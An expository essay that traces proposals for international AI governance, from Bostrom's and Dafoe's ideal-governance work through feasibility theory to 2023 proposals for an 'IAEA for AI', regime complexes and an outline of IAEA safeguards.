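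Caplan and Bostrom also reason differently about waiting. Caplan wrote that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as people believed at the time. Bostrom argues against this general line of thought that states may need years to negotiate an agreement and build the means to enforce it, while a dangerous discovery might leave them only days or hours. He considers a compromise in which governments develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance but use it far below its full extent. He admits that even on standby, this capacity could make oppression more likely. The compromise would also require every later government to leave the system mostly unused, including governments very different from the ones that built it.

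## Ideal governance and the question of feasibility

Between 2016 and 2018, speculation about a global authority for AI became a research programme at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first wrote in 2016, offered advice for states, technology firms, investors and charities. At a conference in Boston, Dafoe (2017) called for a careful study of humanity's highest interests in an age of transformative AI.

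The political scientist Allan Dafoe named this study "AI ideal governance" in *AI Governance* (2018), which divides the field into three clusters of research and compares them to building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how to make it safe, much as a builder must know the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" covers rivalry and cooperation among firms, governments and publics, who resemble developers and residents with competing plans for the land. "AI ideal governance" is the study of what all these parties would build if they could cooperate well enough, and corresponds to the city's master plan.

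Dafoe listed four extreme dangers: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and competition that slowly forces everyone to give up what they care about. He thought the right institutions might be nearly necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. But different dangers require different institutions, since a world authority strong enough to end the competition might itself become totalitarian.

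In his discussion of AI politics, Dafoe described four kinds of international body that might prevent an arms race. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one, like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization, would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violations. A third kind would have enough power to enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the dangerous technology, as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have done. Dafoe considered the standards body feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He mostly asked questions about the others, including what could persuade great powers to give up so much control.

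### What the ideal was for

Dafoe gave two main reasons to study an ideal that nobody could yet put into practice. People need to know what they are trying to achieve, and rivals may cooperate more readily if they can see a long-term plan that serves their interests. He also thought some commitments were easier to make early. For instance, many parties might agree to share the wealth from AI while nobody knows who will profit most.

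Researchers studying values would ask what different publics, elites, companies and cultures want from AI, and how to choose principles that can improve as people learn more about their own values. Dafoe saw a basic tension between security and autonomy. Researchers studying institutions would ask who may decide what, and under which voting rules. They would also ask whether safety requires central control of AI development, or surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, or whether several cooperating powers could manage without either. Dafoe wanted to find the arrangement that infringed least on everyone's freedom and could still resist capture by a dictator or an oppressive majority.

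He also considered that one country or coalition might win the race and impose order on the world. He promised to discuss the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon", meaning a dominant power, but the chapter on ideal governance does not list them. The closest he comes is describing a well-governed international AI coalition. It would have a constitutional commitment to the common good, ways to assure its members' publics and leaders that it was well run, and credible ways to show outsiders that it did not threaten them. A hegemon would find it hardest to reassure outsiders, because it could harm them whatever it intended.

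The chapter is four pages long, and Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda and of the field. He described the remaining problem as sequencing, meaning how to get from the present to a future most people would find appealing. His agenda contains very little on how to do that.

### Directions instead of a constitution

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, tried to make progress without agreeing on an ideal. They called their method a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow attached to every point. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows how that position should shift if superintelligence is coming.

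Suppose someone thinks governments should now give economic equality an emphasis of X. Superintelligence would create special circumstances, Y, in which that person should give it a different emphasis, f_Y(X). A socialist and a libertarian begin with different values of X and may still disagree afterwards, but the same function might lead both to put more emphasis on equality. The method is useful only if these shifts form a pattern. Bostrom and colleagues concede that f would be only a lookup table if every ideology changed in its own way. They also leave out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, two rivals might each gain a reason to attack the other, but neither would want everyone to put more emphasis on attacking.

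They arrive at twelve desiderata, or desirable qualities, under four headings.

**Efficiency.** Progress should be fast enough for people alive today to enjoy some of the benefits, and developers should have safety techniques that work without excessive cost or delay. Political systems should get through the change without too much chaos. The most contentious item is "conditional stabilization", which means that drastic measures should be taken in time if nothing else can prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this might require a feasible way to establish a singleton or a regime of intensive global surveillance.

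**Allocation.** A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits. Great wealth would also make generosity cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Whether the rich gave anything at all would then matter more than whether they were very generous. Bostrom and colleagues call this willingness to give at least a little "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive quantity. They also want enough continuity to keep wealth and power from becoming needlessly concentrated or changing hands at random.

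Digital minds might be able to suffer, so governance should prevent people from mistreating them. Governance would also need a population policy, because software can copy itself. If digital minds could vote, one of them could win an election by making enough copies of itself. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let people buy influence by paying for copies.

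**Process.** Decision-makers would need unusual wisdom and technical understanding. They would also need to act quickly, or be able to slow AI down enough for ordinary procedures to keep up. And they would have to revise familiar norms such as consent, which would mean little if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

These qualities are useful for finding the weak points of a proposal. Goertzel's AI Nanny, for example, would do well on stabilisation but badly on expeditious progress. However, several of the qualities conflict, such as rapid global decisions and avoiding concentrated power, and Bostrom and colleagues don't say how much of one to give up for another. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises the further doubt that nobody can tell what share of the important desiderata the list includes, though Bostrom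 and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

### What "feasible" means

An end state is a lasting political arrangement intended for a world with advanced AI. Critics usually object that proposed end states are infeasible, which can mean anything from impossible to currently unpopular. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith noted that political philosophers had never explored feasibility systematically. They began with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about.

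Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, made this more precise by asking who "we" are. On her definition, an outcome is feasible if and only if some agent can take an action that has a positive probability of bringing it about. The agent may be a person or an organised group, such as a fruit-pickers' union that can harvest a vineyard before the grapes rot. A crowd with no way of making decisions together is not an agent, and neither is "humanity". Someone who thinks humanity could found a world authority therefore has to name the governments or organisations that would do it and the steps they would take.

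On this definition, an outcome is either feasible or not, and nearly every outcome counts as feasible. Lawford-Smith therefore thinks it more useful to ask how feasible an outcome is. One measure is the highest value of P(O | a), the probability of outcome O given action a, across all the actions open to the agent. Because this probability is conditional on the agent taking the action, it excludes the chance that the agent will decide not to.

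*The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) distinguishes between hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, make an outcome impossible. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, only make it less likely, and people can sometimes change them. An agent's own reluctance does not count as a constraint. A small country may truthfully call an AI treaty infeasible because the United States and China would refuse to sign, but neither government can cite its own refusal as the reason, because signing is its choice.

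Time matters too. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it today but can enrol in a class, so speaking it later is feasible. People who argue about AI governance often confuse three different cases:

- **Impossible.** No certification agency could have a procedure that correctly determines, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever do something harmful. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules this out. An agency could still approve only those programs that it could show to be safe.
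- **Politically unlikely now.** The United States and China could hand their largest AI data centres to an international authority. No law of nature prevents it, but each government would have to trust the other and overcome powerful interests at home.
- **Possible after a shock.** If an AI system caused a disaster that killed many people, governments might accept compulsory inspection of AI companies that they had rejected a month earlier. The atomic bombings had a similar effect on American policy in 1946.

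No decent agent would set out to cause a shock the way one might set out to take a language class. But governments can prepare by drafting a treaty or training inspectors, which makes a good response more feasible if a disaster comes. A disaster can also remove options. If one great power blamed the other for it, inspection might become less likely.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why feasibility matters when choosing what to work on. Suppose a modest agency would be worth 10 units and has a 60% chance of success if its supporters try to create it, while a world authority would be worth 100 and has a 2% chance. The agency is the better project, with an expected value of 6 against 2. If a shock raised the authority's chance to 20%, its expected value would rise to 20. This calculation leaves out the harm a failed attempt could do. Lawford-Smith warns that weighing feasibility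 against desirability alone ignores such risks, and a failed attempt at world government could do much more damage than a failed attempt at an agency.

Silva discusses a further difficulty raised by the political philosopher David Wiens, which is that two goals may each be achievable alone when there are not enough resources for both. A government might have enough AI experts to staff an international inspectorate or a joint laboratory, but not both. Silva replies that people should first assess each goal separately and consider combinations only when deciding what to do. That seems reasonable, but people who propose new AI bodies should remember to consider combinations, since most of their proposals would draw on the same small group of specialists and diplomats.

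### Whether the next step needs an ideal

Knowing how feasible each option is does not settle which one is better. Philosophers disagree about whether judging that requires knowing what the ideal would be. The debate mostly concerns John Rawls, the American philosopher who tried to work out the principles of a perfectly just society before asking how to improve an unjust one.

In *The Idea of Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2008) argues that reformers don't need a picture of the ideal. We can judge whether one painting is better than another without identifying the perfect painting. Even when we know the best option, it may not help us compare the others. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain in the world doesn't help us judge whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

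Sen argues that knowing the ideal is not enough to rank the options by their distance from it, because an arrangement can depart from the ideal in several ways and we would still have to decide how to weigh them. Suppose an ideal AI treaty would have strict inspections and include every country. One real treaty has strict inspections but leaves out most poor countries, while another includes everyone but has weak inspections. We could not tell from even a perfect description of the ideal treaty which of the two is closer to it.

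Sen also accepts that some arrangements cannot be ranked against each other. People may agree that A is better than C without being able to rank B against either. Such a partial ordering might never identify a best one, but it can still justify replacing C with A.

Sen quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who followed Hobbes in linking justice to sovereignty and concluded that "the idea of global justice without a world government is a chimera". Sen blames this conclusion on the habit of looking only for perfectly just institutions. People who campaign for more justice in the world don't expect perfection, and they can recognise an improvement without a world state.

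John Simmons, an American political philosopher, defended Rawls's approach of working out the ideal first in a 2010 paper. He thought a reform should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to move society towards full justice. Using Sen's image, he pointed out that a climber who wants to reach the highest peak should not simply head for the higher of two nearby hills, because the lower one may be the one on the route to the summit.

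The danger is easy to imagine for AI. One treaty might reduce the risk considerably but give every member a permanent veto over changes. Another might do less at first but let a majority of members strengthen it later. Sen's method could still handle this choice by comparing the whole future that each treaty makes likely. That would require a view about where each treaty leads, which is part of what Simmons wanted, but not a description of perfect justice.

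Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) takes a middle position. It argues that reformers need ideals to decide how to weigh different principles of justice, or whether one generation should make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. It adds that philosophers already put much effort into ideals and should shift some of it to practical change. The case for ideals carries over easily to AI governance, but the call to shift effort away from them does not, because Dafoe found work on ideals to be the least developed area of the field.

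### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of the second best. They showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer desirable, so moving closer to the ideal in one respect can make things worse.

Suppose a single company sells a risky AI service. It can sell Q units at a price of 12 − Q. Each unit costs 2 to provide and does 6 worth of expected harm to other people. Buyers value Q units at 12Q − Q²/2 in total. Subtracting the combined cost and harm of 8 per unit leaves a net benefit to society of 4Q − Q²/2, which is greatest when Q is 4. Sales would reach that level if competition brought the price down to the seller's cost and a charge of 6 per unit made sellers pay for the harm.

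| Arrangement | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no charge for harm | 5 | 7.5 |
| Monopoly, full charge | 2 | 6 |
| Competition, no charge | 10 | −10 |
| Competition, full charge | 4 | 8 |

The monopoly without a charge meets neither condition, yet it is almost as good as the ideal, because a monopolist keeps sales low to raise the price, which incidentally limits the harm. Introducing both competition and the charge would improve matters, but competition alone would be disastrous, and the charge alone would also lower the benefit.

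The example shows a problem with following the arrows of the vector field one at a time. Faster decision-making might improve an authority that answers to its members but be dangerous in one that does not. Similarly, merging competing AI projects might bring the world closer to an ideal joint project but make it less safe if no outside body could yet supervise the merged project.

This example supports both sides of the philosophical debate. As Simmons would expect, someone who considered only one reform at a time would keep the monopoly, whereas someone who knew the ideal would see the point of making both reforms together. But someone using Sen's method would also find the right answer by comparing the four rows of the table, provided that somebody had thought to include the last one. Describing an ideal may therefore be most useful for adding options to compare, including combinations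 that nobody would reach by small steps.

Wiens reaches a similarly limited conclusion. In 2015 he argued that ideal theories are uninformative for certain practical purposes. In a 2023 note he accepted most of a critique by Eva Erman and Niklas Möller and restated his case, allowing that ideals may be informative for other purposes.

### Three objections and a problem of reputation

By 2022 ideal governance research still had few practitioners, and one of its defenders took up three arguments against it.

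One argument was that ideals are dangerous because a blueprint for society may leave no room for people who want to live differently, and people pursuing a beautiful goal may excuse suffering on the way. The defence was that a plan can protect variety by governing institutions and leaving private life alone, and that people can treat an ideal as provisional and change it as they learn more. This is a good answer for a research paper, but it is less reassuring once a powerful authority has adopted an ideal, since its officials may not welcome revisions.

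Another argument was that visions of a distant future discourage people by showing how far away it is, whereas fear of catastrophe moves them to act. The defender replied that people are motivated by different things, including, for some, hope. The evidence was mainly examples, such as the influence of science fiction on technology companies.

Critics also doubted that ideals could guide action when the future of AI is so uncertain. The defender replied that the choice of goal affects policy well before anyone reaches the goal. For example, a society that wants AI to take over only the dull jobs should develop systems that work alongside people, while a society that wants to end work altogether should prepare something like a universal basic income. The defender also recommended strategies that could succeed in several ways, so that a wrong forecast would not ruin them.

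The most effective criticism, made in a reply to the defence, concerned reputation. The critic argued that almost any detailed account of a world transformed by AI will seem weird, just as a modern democracy would have baffled an educated person in a medieval kingdom. Discussing questions such as the legal status of digital workers could make the whole field look foolish and drive away possible allies. Research on nearer problems, such as how to design a company's board, would avoid the embarrassment, but other groups were already doing it. The defender conceded not having taken this problem seriously enough in the original argument, but maintained that some ideal theories were not so strange.

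The critic's point is about a soft constraint, and soft constraints change. Superintelligence, for example, was once too odd for a diplomat to mention, but within a few years it was an ordinary subject of policy. Some researchers returned to studying end states in 2025 and 2026. In 2022, though, a researcher who wanted governments to listen had good reason to propose something that looked familiar.

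## How comparisons with existing agencies became the usual method by 2023

A plan for governing AI sounds less strange if it resembles something governments already have. This is part of the appeal of the institutional analogy, an argument that an AI body should share the design of a named existing organisation because it faces a similar problem. In its most popular version, the argument goes like this:

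1. Name a problem. Companies or states might build dangerously capable AI without taking enough care.
2. Infer the function that would deal with it. Somebody independent has to check what they are building.
3. Find an agency that performs this function. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities.
4. Copy the design. States should found an agency with a governing board, a technical staff and inspectors who visit data centres.

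A comparison with an existing agency supports a conclusion about AI only if the two problems are alike in the respects that make the agency work, and if the conditions the agency depends on also hold for AI.

The problem an AI agency should solve is hard to name because AI has so many uses. People who ask for one may have in mind autonomous weapons, biased hiring software or a superintelligence that escapes human control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that critics of the nuclear comparison often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful across the whole economy. The problem people start from also largely determines which agency they take as a model. Someone who starts from poor countries' lack of access to AI will probably choose a vaccine fund, while someone who starts from an arms race will choose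 weapons inspectors.

Several functions may also address the same problem. If rival companies are cutting corners on safety, governments could inspect them, merge them into one project or limit their supply of chips. The analogy gives no reason to prefer any of these, and people who already have an agency in mind may choose whatever it does. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants of 1946 started from the problem instead, and proposed an international owner although they had no such agency to copy.

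An agency may do only part of what it is known for. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, points out that the IAEA leaves action against violators to the UN Security Council and member states. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA could therefore find dangerous projects but would depend on others to stop them.

An agency's success may depend on things outside the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty backs the IAEA, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering have no comparable treaty. Today's IAEA also took decades to build, and it gained some of its main inspection powers only in 1997, forty years after its founding. AI may also differ physically from nuclear technology. In reply to the objection that AI is intangible software, the paper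 says that training the most advanced models takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. This is a good reply for the training stage, but not for a finished model that someone has copied.

A comparison can be useful even when copying the original design would fail. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on a close resemblance between the two technologies. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how rival states behave. Others use the nuclear record as a warning, and learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Copying a design is much more demanding, because the two technologies have to be alike in the details.

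### Academic proposals, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, an American computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. Governments, companies and academics would use it to discuss policy and set standards. They said almost nobody was then discussing how to organise international AI regulation.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erdélyi and Goldsmith revised the proposal and asked how binding the organisation's rules should be. They defined "hard law" as precise and binding rules that a third party has authority to interpret and enforce, and "soft law" as rules that are weaker in at least one of these respects. Hard law had advantages for AI because violations would be difficult to detect and states would have strong reasons to cheat as the technology changed the balance of power between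 them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded that a body with binding legislative and enforcement authority would suit the problem better, but that states would not agree to one until they were much clearer about its purpose. They therefore recommended starting with an informal organisation that issued non-binding recommendations.

They supported this with precedents. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began as a fairly loose arrangement and eventually became the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has stayed informal and works well. These cases show that an informal arrangement can become a formal organisation or stay informal, but they give little help in predicting which would happen with AI. By 2020 they had also stopped insisting on a new organisation. The OECD, UNESCO and others had begun work on AI, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought another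 body would be counterproductive if one of these could do the job.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether one organisation should be in charge at all. They compared whole fields of international cooperation instead of single agencies, including trade, which is highly centralised under the WTO, and the environment, which is covered by hundreds of separate agreements.

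A central body has more power than a set of separate agreements and costs less to take part in. The WTO's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Separate agreements can also work against each other. From 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a fix.

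On the other hand, central bodies are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties, although it also covered harder subjects, so the number of countries does not explain the whole difference. A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. And if a single flagship organisation fails, it may discredit better proposals made later.

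Cihon and colleagues thought some effects could be good or bad. When there are several organisations, states can go "forum shopping" for the one that suits them. Rich countries did this to move negotiations on intellectual property to friendlier bodies over the protests of developing countries, but campaigners against landmines also did it to escape a stalled forum and win a ban. Cihon and colleagues concluded that much depends on design details, and that locking in a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, coordinated their work and filled the gaps.

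They acknowledge a weakness in their evidence. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American backing, and their strength may simply reflect American power. If so, an AI organisation with the same structure would be much weaker without similar support.

### Three months in 2023

These papers had few readers. The comparison with the IAEA reached many more on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released their models. Companies could first adopt parts of the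 scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law.

An authority that could restrict the release of AI models would be closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 than to the IAEA that states eventually accepted. The post thus used the IAEA's name for an agency with some of the powers of the 1946 proposal, which states had rejected.

OpenAI also suggested that governments might set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or that everyone might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Both ideas were more ambitious than an inspection agency, but the agency received most of the attention. OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, and it asked for no licences or audits for models below the threshold. The strict regulation it proposed would therefore have applied only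 to products it did not yet sell.

Three weeks later, at a UN press briefing mainly about disinformation, António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, 2023). He mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive had recently met his senior managers. Asked by a reporter to expand, he praised the IAEA as "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create an AI agency.

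Guterres and OpenAI admired the IAEA for different reasons, so their plans were less alike than the shared precedent made them look. OpenAI wanted inspectors with power over a few dangerous projects. Guterres valued its expertise, and in the same briefing he doubted that fixed rules could work for a technology that changed so quickly.

In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the method much more systematic. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as university researchers. They began with four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, making AI development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks. They then listed eight functions that international bodies might perform and marked whether each would help with each objective ("yes", "no" or "maybe"). Finally, they grouped functions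 that seemed to belong together and had precedents in existing organisations, which gave them four bodies.

| Proposed body | Main functions | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess; political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Slow standard-setting; weak reasons for states to join; unclear scope |
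| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it | Gavi (a vaccine partnership), the IAEA's fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 | Spread of dangerous technology; access alone may not help poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory; ITER, a fusion project | Companies may refuse access to their models; researchers would leave the companies |

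Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many questions remain open despite the precedents. The IPCC's recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. They think a commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances but might fail to produce a consensus. They also wonder whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of development aid would. It might offer states access to its AI in return for accepting safety rules, but sharing more powerful AI would be more dangerous.

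Monitoring is also difficult because training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $1 million in 2027. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would gradually miss models as capable as those they had once considered dangerous. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way.

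In Ho and colleagues' scheme, the only functions that would definitely help with rivalry between states are monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Bostrom and other early writers had wanted a world authority to end this rivalry, yet these are the functions Ho and colleagues are most tentative about. Their Governance Organization would only "possibly" monitor compliance, and they say little about how any organisation would control inputs. They do not claim that their grouping is the most promising one, and they leave open whether the bodies should be new and whether the conditions for the bodies to succeed will exist.

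### A survey of 49 proposals

By late 2023 there were enough proposals for a long survey, *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos (2023). They set aside approaches that need no new organisation, such as national laws that affect foreign companies or the extension of existing treaties and agencies to AI. They concentrated on plans for new bodies modelled on past or present ones, with some attention to entirely new designs. They sorted the plans into seven models by function and collected precedents, proposals and criticisms for each.

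The current version of the survey covers 49 proposals (47 in an earlier version), along with 35 precedents that writers on AI often mention and 24 that they seldom mention. The table lists some of the precedents.

| Model | Precedents that recur | Precedents that writers neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity | The Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee |
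| Political consensus and norms | OECD, G7, G20 | Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | WTO, aviation and shipping organisations, IAEA | The European programme that monitors air pollution across borders |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, nuclear export controls, the 1946 Authority | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
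| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | World Health Organization's emergency warnings |
| Joint research | CERN, ITER, the International Space Station | LIGO, which detects gravitational waves |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, the IAEA's fuel bank | UN Industrial Development Organization |

The IAEA is a common precedent for three of the seven models, as a regulator, an inspectorate and a supplier of fuel. This range of roles helps explain why it is a popular comparison and why the phrase "an IAEA for AI" is so ambiguous.

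A count like this is good evidence that a field contains many different ideas, and it helps identify gaps. The survey's list of neglected precedents may be its most practical contribution. But the count cannot show that people usually think about AI governance by analogy, because Maas and Villalobos deliberately looked for proposals based on analogies. It also does not measure support, because a detailed plan counts the same as a suggestion of a few lines, and one paper can add several entries, as Ho and colleagues' did.

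Maas and Villalobos conclude that "most of the time proposals are vague" and do not specify what the new body would need in order to work, so many authors identify an agency that performs the right function but do not copy its design. Maas and Villalobos also warn that plans modelled on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much the world has changed. States now tend to extend existing bodies instead of founding new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

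### Whether the ideas narrowed

Proposals for treaties and agencies to govern AI appeared well before 2023, so that year doesn't clearly mark a shift from imagining world authorities to imagining agencies. In 2013 Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate or suspend research on AI or another new technology if experts found reasonable grounds for concern. In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) argued for one regulator covering every application of AI. France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the G7 rejected it the following year. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA in 2021, two years before OpenAI did.

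Sweeping proposals also continued. In 2023 Andrea Miotti called for an international consortium to run the world's only facility for the most advanced AI, and for a moratorium to stop everyone else from building systems that use more than a set amount of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI development. Some earlier plans are hard to classify. The survey lists a "UN-backed AI-control agency" under enforcement, although Alexey Turchin and colleagues, who proposed it, described it as "functionally equivalent to a world government" for containing AI.

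These examples show that both kinds of idea existed before 2023 and that both persisted, but their proportions may still have changed. Suppose five of ten early proposals were sweeping, compared with ten of sixty later ones. The number of sweeping proposals would have doubled while their share fell from a half to a sixth. Nobody seems to have counted the proposals by year, and a fair count would be difficult because the early ones are scattered across mailing lists and obscure journals.

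The speakers and the audience changed. Yudkowsky had defended his Sysop on mailing lists, and Bostrom wrote mainly for philosophers and general readers. In 2023 the founders of a leading AI company and the head of the United Nations were addressing governments that might act within months. Some of the people were the same, including Allan Dafoe of DeepMind, who co-wrote Ho and colleagues' paper, which mostly develops the weaker kinds of international body from his 2018 agenda.

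A modest proposal is also weak evidence that its author had modest aims. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought the problem called for an organisation with binding powers, but they proposed an informal one because they believed states would accept nothing stronger. A survey of proposals records the informal organisation but not the reasoning behind it. Many authors in 2023 may have reasoned the same way.

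People can argue by analogy and still make ambitious proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as its strongest precedents, and Hatz found that the 1946 plans can make radical proposals for AI respectable. Analogies narrow the discussion mainly when people compare AI only with agencies that states have actually founded. On this evidence, the range of ideas changed less than the range that influential people were willing to discuss in public.

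### A regime complex in place of a single agency

In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* said that the search for a single institution had already faded. It argued that AI raised too many kinds of problem, and involved too many companies and rival states, for any one body to manage. The likely result was a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with none in charge. Climate policy is an example, with its treaties, scientific panel, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities.

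The Carnegie Endowment assigns four functions to a regime complex for AI: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing the benefits, and protecting collective security, including against risks from AGI. Different institutions could work on these at the same time, each with members suited to its task. For instance, a universal body might help poor countries gain access to AI while a small group of capable states tested the most advanced models. Governments could also begin with voluntary commitments instead of waiting years for a treaty.

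The Carnegie paper says that people who list precedents for AI have seldom examined whether they fit, which was a fair criticism of much of the work of 2023. But a regime complex is also a model taken from elsewhere, and the examples of it support different conclusions. The paper treats cyberspace as a warning of how far governance can fragment when major powers disagree. It acknowledges that overlapping institutions can leave gaps or duplicate each other's work, and that dissatisfied states can go forum shopping or found rival bodies. Cihon and colleagues had raised most of these problems four years earlier, when they left open whether the existing bodies would organise themselves or conflict.

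The prediction of a regime complex has held up well, since no single agency has taken charge of AI. But the claim that the search for one had faded was premature. Proposals for an IAEA for AI were still appearing in 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese and foreign experts prepared together, used lessons from other fields to argue for a system centred on the United Nations.

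Whether a regime complex would be enough depends on the danger. If some countries adopt weaker rules on biased software, their people are worse off, but the rest of the world can carry on and learn from the difference. If a single reckless project could cause a global catastrophe, however, its owners could base it in any country that had joined none of the relevant institutions, and no body in the complex would have authority over that country.

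## Inspection on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency

People who fear a single reckless AI project usually want inspectors who could find it in any country, and they most often cite the IAEA as an example. Its safeguards use accounting and inspections to check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites.

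### From declaration to referral

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five nuclear powers that it recognises are exempt, though they have volunteered some civil sites for inspection. The IAEA's Statute and the IAEA's safeguards glossary describe a procedure with roughly six steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.
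2. Operators keep accounts. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. Inspectors measure what is there and call any shortfall "material unaccounted for". A small shortfall may be innocent, because material sticks to pipes and filters.
3. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container.
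4. Inspectors count fuel, take samples and compare the plant with its declared design. They watch for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies, or material borrowed from another site for the day of the visit. In states that have accepted an additional protocol of 1997, they can also look for material that nobody declared.
5. If inspectors find non-compliance, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35 states on the Board of Governors.
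6. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

### Eight kilograms and one month

Since inspectors cannot account for every gram, the agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone might make one bomb after normal manufacturing losses. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, assuming the state had already built and tested everything else.

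| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
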